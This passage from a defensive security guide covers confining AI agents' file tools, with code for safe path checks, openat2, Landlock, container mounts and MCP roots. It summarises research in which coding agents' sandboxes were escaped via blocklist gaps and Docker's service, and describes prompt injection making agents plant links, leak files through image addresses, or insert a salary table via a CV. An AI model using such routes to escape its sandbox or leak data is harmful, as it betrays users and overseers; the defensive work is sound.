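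The other three findings were of different kinds. Antigravity's sandbox on the Mac relied on a blocklist, which did not block some system features that could run code outside the sandbox. Codex approved a command because its name looked harmless, without checking what its options could do. Agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could contact Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox and could do things the agents could not.

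Pillar lists five of the seven findings as fixed. The other two affect Antigravity, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google considered them hard to exploit and did not patch them. The attacks require a developer to trust a project that contains malicious text, but developers often open unfamiliar projects. Pillar benefits from drawing attention to the problem because it sells a product that monitors this kind of activity, but the published fixes support most of its findings.

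Moving the agent into a microVM does not solve this problem if the microVM and the host share the project folder. Prasakis's microVM sandbox, SideKernel, aims to protect the host's other files, but its threat model does not extend that protection to shared folders. NVIDIA's ban on configuration changes would block many of these attacks, but only if its list includes every file that a program outside the sandbox might run or take instructions from.

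It is safer to give the agent a separate copy of the project and check its changes before any program on the host opens them. *Tracekit Box* does this by deciding file by file which changes may leave the sandbox. Changes to ordinary source code also need checking before the developer runs the program outside the sandbox, because that code will then have all the developer's permissions.

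## Confining a file tool to the files it needs

A file tool is usually ordinary code inside the host application, so its developer can often control which file each call opens without isolating the whole program. The simplest method is to check the path the model supplies. Stronger methods either have the operating system enforce the limit or keep paths out of the model's output.

### Checking the resolved path

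This Python function reads only files in /srv/docs, the folder from the earlier examples:

```python
from pathlib import Path

BASE = Path("/srv/docs").resolve(strict=True)

def read_document(requested):
    path = (BASE / requested).resolve(strict=True)
    if not path.is_relative_to(BASE):
        raise PermissionError("not available")
    return path.read_text()
```

The `resolve` method follows every symbolic link and `..` in a path and returns the file's real location. With `strict` set to `True`, it raises an error if the file doesn't exist. The `is_relative_to` method then compares the two paths one component at a time, so a file in `docs-private` doesn't count as being inside `docs`. This check also rejects an absolute path such as `/etc/passwd`.

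The path has to be resolved before is_relative_to checks it. According to Python's documentation, is_relative_to works only on text and does not treat two dots specially. Without resolve, it would accept /srv/docs/../payroll.csv. The function os.path.commonprefix compares paths character by character, so it returns "/usr/l" for /usr/lib and /usr/local/lib. Python's documentation warns that this is not a secure way to compare paths.

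The function can still reveal whether an outside file exists, because a missing file causes a different error from a forbidden one. The host application should return the same message for both.

A tool that creates files needs a different check, because a new file has no real location to resolve. The tool can resolve and check the parent folder, accept only a plain file name, and open the file in Python's "x" mode, which fails if anything, including a link, already has that name. Anthropic's Filesystem server also checked the parent folder, but then approved a link that already existed there.

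The function above looks up the path twice, once for the check and again when read_text opens the file. If someone replaces report.txt with a link to the payroll file between the two lookups, the function returns the payroll file after checking only the report. Go's developers warn that resolving links before validating a path does not prevent this race. The documentation for *filepath securejoin*, a Go library based on code from several container runtimes, calls the library's original function "fundamentally unsafe" for the same reason.

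Some developers tell the operating system not to follow a link in the last part of the path, but an attacker can still replace a folder earlier in the path with a link.

The race matters only if an attacker can change the folder while the tool is running. If only administrators can write to /srv/docs, the function above is enough. A coding agent's project folder is riskier, because an injected instruction can make the agent itself create links and rename folders.

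### Checking and opening in one step

The kernel can prevent the race by checking the path while it opens the file. The check needs a fixed starting point, which a directory handle can provide. The handle is a reference to an open folder, and it keeps referring to that folder even if someone renames the folder or puts another in its place.

The Unix call openat opens a file relative to a folder's handle, but the handle alone doesn't confine the tool to that folder. According to a Go design proposal, openat still accepts absolute paths, relative paths that lead outside the folder, and links to outside files. Python's os.open function has the same gaps because it makes an ordinary openat call when a developer gives it a handle.

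Linux's newer openat2 call lets a program restrict how the kernel follows the path. In the C language, a tool could use it like this, where docs_fd is the handle for /srv/docs:

```c
struct open_how how = {
    .flags = O_RDONLY | O_CLOEXEC,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS,
};
int fd = openat2(docs_fd, requested, &how, sizeof(how));
```

Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* explains that the RESOLVE_BENEATH flag makes the call fail if any step in the path leads outside the starting folder. Suppose the starting folder is /srv/docs and the model supplies reports/../../payroll.csv. The kernel enters reports, follows the first pair of dots back to docs, and returns an error at the second pair because it would lead up to /srv. The flag also rejects every absolute path and every link with an absolute destination, even one that points back inside the folder.

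If the call succeeds, the tool receives a reference to the open file, and changing what the path points to afterwards doesn't change what the tool reads. The tool has to keep using that reference, because looking up the path again, for example to find the file's size, reintroduces the race condition.

If another program moves folders during the call, the kernel sometimes can't verify that a ".." in the path stayed inside the allowed folder. It then returns an error meaning the tool can try again. An attacker who keeps moving folders could make the call fail repeatedly, so the tool should limit its retries.

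The second option in the code blocks magic links, which are special entries in the Linux folder that describes running processes. In a container, a magic link may lead to an object outside the container. RESOLVE_BENEATH currently blocks magic links too, but the manual advises developers to set the second option as well in case that changes. Another option, RESOLVE_NO_XDEV, stops the path from crossing into another file system mounted inside the permitted folder.

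A hard link is a second name for the same file. If someone gives payroll.csv a second name in /srv/docs, that name is inside the folder, so both openat2 and the Python check accept it.

openat2 requires Linux 5.6 or later, and FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent. The standard C library on most Linux systems gained direct support for the call only in version 2.43, according to LWN's *GNU C Library 2.43 released* (2026). With an older version, a developer has to use the library's general function for making system calls. On Unix systems without openat2, a tool can open one folder at a time with openat, using each new handle to open the next part of the path and refusing links and pairs of dots throughout.

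Go has offered a portable version, os.Root, since release 1.24. According to the Go Blog, os.Root on Windows holds the folder open so that nobody can rename or delete it, and blocks reserved device names such as NUL. When Go code runs on Node.js, however, the race remains, because Node's file functions don't include the openat family. Other Node.js programs, including the reference Filesystem server, have the same limit, so such a server needs protection from outside its own code.

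Even os.Root needed a correction for a flaw in how it listed folders, which Neil (2026) described in *os* in February. After a program opened a folder and listed its contents, an attacker could replace the folder with a link to /etc. When the program asked for details of a listed file, Go looked up the name again and returned details of the file with that name in /etc. The attacker could learn whether an outside file existed, but not what it contained.

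### Restricting the whole process with Landlock

A file tool may pass a path to a PDF library that opens the file without openat2. Landlock still restricts which files the library can open because it applies to the whole process.

*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes how a process can restrict its own access to files. The process lists the kinds of access the kernel should control, such as reading and writing files, and then names the folders where it needs each kind. The kernel refuses those kinds of access everywhere else. The process doesn't need administrator rights to do this, it can't lift the restrictions later, and every program it starts inherits them.

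A tool should set its restrictions early. The kernel checks access when a process opens a file, not each time it reads from it, so files that are already open stay readable. Before version 8 of Landlock's interface, the restrictions also apply only to the thread (one of the sequences of instructions a process can run at once) that requests them and any threads or processes it creates later. If a server has already started other threads, those stay unrestricted.

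Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13, but some kernels are built or started without it. If it is missing, Salaün's example code prints a message and returns without an error. Salaün recommends this best-effort approach so that users get whatever protection their kernel supports. That is reasonable when Landlock is an extra layer, but a tool with no other limit on its file access should refuse to start without it.

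The folders Landlock permits have to include everything the process needs. Python has to read its own libraries, for example, so a file tool in the same process could read them too. Combining Landlock with openat2 solves this, since openat2 confines the path from the model and Landlock still restricts calls that bypass openat2. Under Landlock, a process also can't switch from one customer's folder to another's, so an operator with many customers would need a separate process for each.

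### Mounting only the needed files

If the tool runs in a container, the operator can choose which of the host's folders appear there. If the operator mounts only `/srv/docs`, the payroll file does not appear in the container. A path containing `..`, an absolute path or a link can then lead only to files that are in the container. The chart service's container was restricted in the same way, to a single sales file.

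The container still has some files of its own, including the Linux files that list environment variables, so the operator has to keep secrets out of those too.

A mount exposes whatever the folder contains at the time, so the tool will also be able to read a confidential report that someone saves in /srv/docs next month. Mounting a single customer's folder for each job protects other customers' uploads better than mounting the parent folder and relying on the tool to open the right subfolder.

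Salaün cautions that namespaces, the kernel feature that gives a container its separate view of the system, were not designed for access control and are complex enough to cause security problems themselves. Landlock can add finer rules inside the container, but they must name folders as they appear there. This is because many containers use layered file systems, where a rule for one layer does not apply to the merged result.

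### Identifiers instead of paths

The host application can also avoid receiving a path from the model, as with the assistant that needed only three named reports. The model chooses from a list, such as "d7: Travel policy" and "d8: Parental leave", and returns only the identifier, for example d7. The identifier is opaque, meaning it doesn't reveal where the file is.

This works for large collections if a search tool returns the identifiers of the best matches. It is less suitable for coding agents, because source files refer to each other by path and the agent has to create new files.

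An identifier isn't proof of permission. A user can type d9 into the chat, and the model may pass it on. Long random identifiers are harder to guess, but they can still leak through logs or copied messages. The host application has to check on every request that the user may read the document:

```python
def read_document(user, document_id):
    document = documents.get(document_id)
    if document is None or user.id not in document.readers:
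        raise PermissionError("not available")
    return document.path.read_text()
```

The host application still opens each file by its path, so anyone else who can change the storage folder can cause harm by planting a link or swapping a file. To avoid this, the application can save each upload under a name it generates, in a folder where no other account can write.

### Whose permissions apply

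The last function checks the user's rights because the server's rights are usually much wider. A company's assistant may run under an account that can read every department's files. If the tool relies on that account's permissions, an employee who asks for another department's salary list will get it, even if they couldn't open the file directly.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its standard name. It describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own folder so that it could save usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same folder. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing data because the compiler had permission to write there.

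The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking the file name would not have been enough because, as Hardy points out, users could have good reasons to name a file in that folder, and other files there were sensitive besides the billing file. The rule for when a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

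Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use. (CaMeL's tags are also called capabilities but work differently.) The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A directory handle combined with RESOLVE_BENEATH comes close to this. The host application gives the tool a handle for one user's folder, and the tool can use any path within it but none outside.

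The remedy for the company's assistant is to read each file with the employee's permissions. The host application can send the employee's login token to the document store, or run the file tool under the employee's account. As with cancelling an order, the employee's identity has to come from the login session, not from the tool call.

The same rule applies to copies of the files. A search index built under the server's account contains text from every department, so the host application has to filter the results by the employee's permissions before the model receives them.

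A file tool sometimes needs to check the permissions of people other than the one who typed the request. In a group chat, everyone sees the reply, so the tool should read only files that all the members may read. In a build pipeline that responds to public bug reports, a stranger may be steering the agent, so the agent needs no more access to the project than a stranger has.

### Writing files and sending out their contents

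Many file tools only need to read files. A tool that must write should have a separate output folder containing nothing that another program runs or loads, because a written file can lead to code execution. Salaün similarly recommends narrow permissions, such as read-only access to a documents folder and read-write access to a temporary one, rather than read access to the whole home directory.

A read-only rule may not block every change to a file. In Landlock, truncating a file, which cuts off its contents, does not require the right to write to files. Salaün advises developers to grant or refuse the rights to write and truncate together, but the first two versions of Landlock's interface can't refuse truncation. On systems with those versions, ordinary file permissions or a read-only mount can prevent it.

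Limits on reading and writing don't control where a file's contents go next. When a tool reads a sensitive file, the host application can mark the conversation as sensitive and switch off tools that send data outside, such as email, web requests and public comments. The mark should last as long as the model's context and carry over to any summary of it.

The chat window needs the same limit. If it automatically loads images from web addresses in the model's reply, an attacker can have the model put file contents into an image address, and loading the image sends those contents to the server at that address.

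This restriction sometimes blocks legitimate work, such as emailing a confidential report to a colleague. The host application can then ask the user to approve the exact text and recipient. It can also let the user start a new conversation that doesn't contain the file.

Landlock can block outgoing connections only by port number, so a rule that permits port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, permits connections to every website that uses it. A file tool that needs the network should therefore use a filtering proxy, as sandboxed code does.

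### Roots in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a feature called roots, which lets the client, the application that connects to an MCP server, send the server a list of relevant folders. The list doesn't prevent the server from reading other files, though a developer might assume it does.

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026), describes roots as "informational guidance" and states that the protocol does not enforce them. Clients must expose only roots with appropriate permissions and must validate the addresses they send. The specification only recommends that servers respect root boundaries and check paths against them.

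According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation (2025), requiring servers to enforce roots would mean little because the client can't control the code that servers run. Roots can prevent accidents when a server respects them, but they can't stop a malicious server.

The July 2026 revision also deprecates roots, so new software should not adopt them, though they will stay in the specification for at least twelve months. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling and Logging* explains that adoption was low, their meaning was vague and clearer alternatives exist.

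Some of the recommended alternatives are safer than others. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, part of the documentation for Python developers, suggests passing paths as ordinary tool arguments. That is fine for telling a server which folder to work on, but the model fills in those arguments, so anyone who influences the model can change the folder. The limit on which files the server can access should be set in the server's configuration, which the specification also lists as an alternative. If the user doesn't fully trust the server, the operating system should enforce the limit.

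### The remedies compared

The table shows whether each remedy stops a tool meant to read only files in /srv/docs from reading a file outside it. It leaves out rules on writing and outgoing data because they don't affect which file the tool reads.

| Remedy | Parent reference | Absolute path | Shared prefix | Symbolic link | File swapped after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve, then compare components | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
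| Directory handle with plain openat | no | no | no | no | no |
| openat2 with RESOLVE_BENEATH | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Landlock | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mounting only /srv/docs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Opaque identifiers | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Requesting user's permissions | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| MCP roots | no | no | no | no | no |

Landlock protects a file outside /srv/docs only if the file isn't in another folder that the process may read. The table's entries for mounting refer to the host's files, since the tool can still open the container's own. Opaque identifiers fail in the last two columns only if someone else can change the storage folder. The user's permissions stop the tool from opening files that the user can't open, but the tool can still read the user's other files outside /srv/docs.

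These remedies don't prevent misuse of a file the tool is rightly allowed to read. Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to compare a job applicant's expected pay with the company's salary bands and draft a reply. The recruiter may read the salary file, the path is correct, and the email is supposed to go to the applicant. If the applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to include the full salary table, every check on the file still passes. A rule on outgoing data can make the assistant wait for approval, but the recruiter still has to notice the table in the draft.
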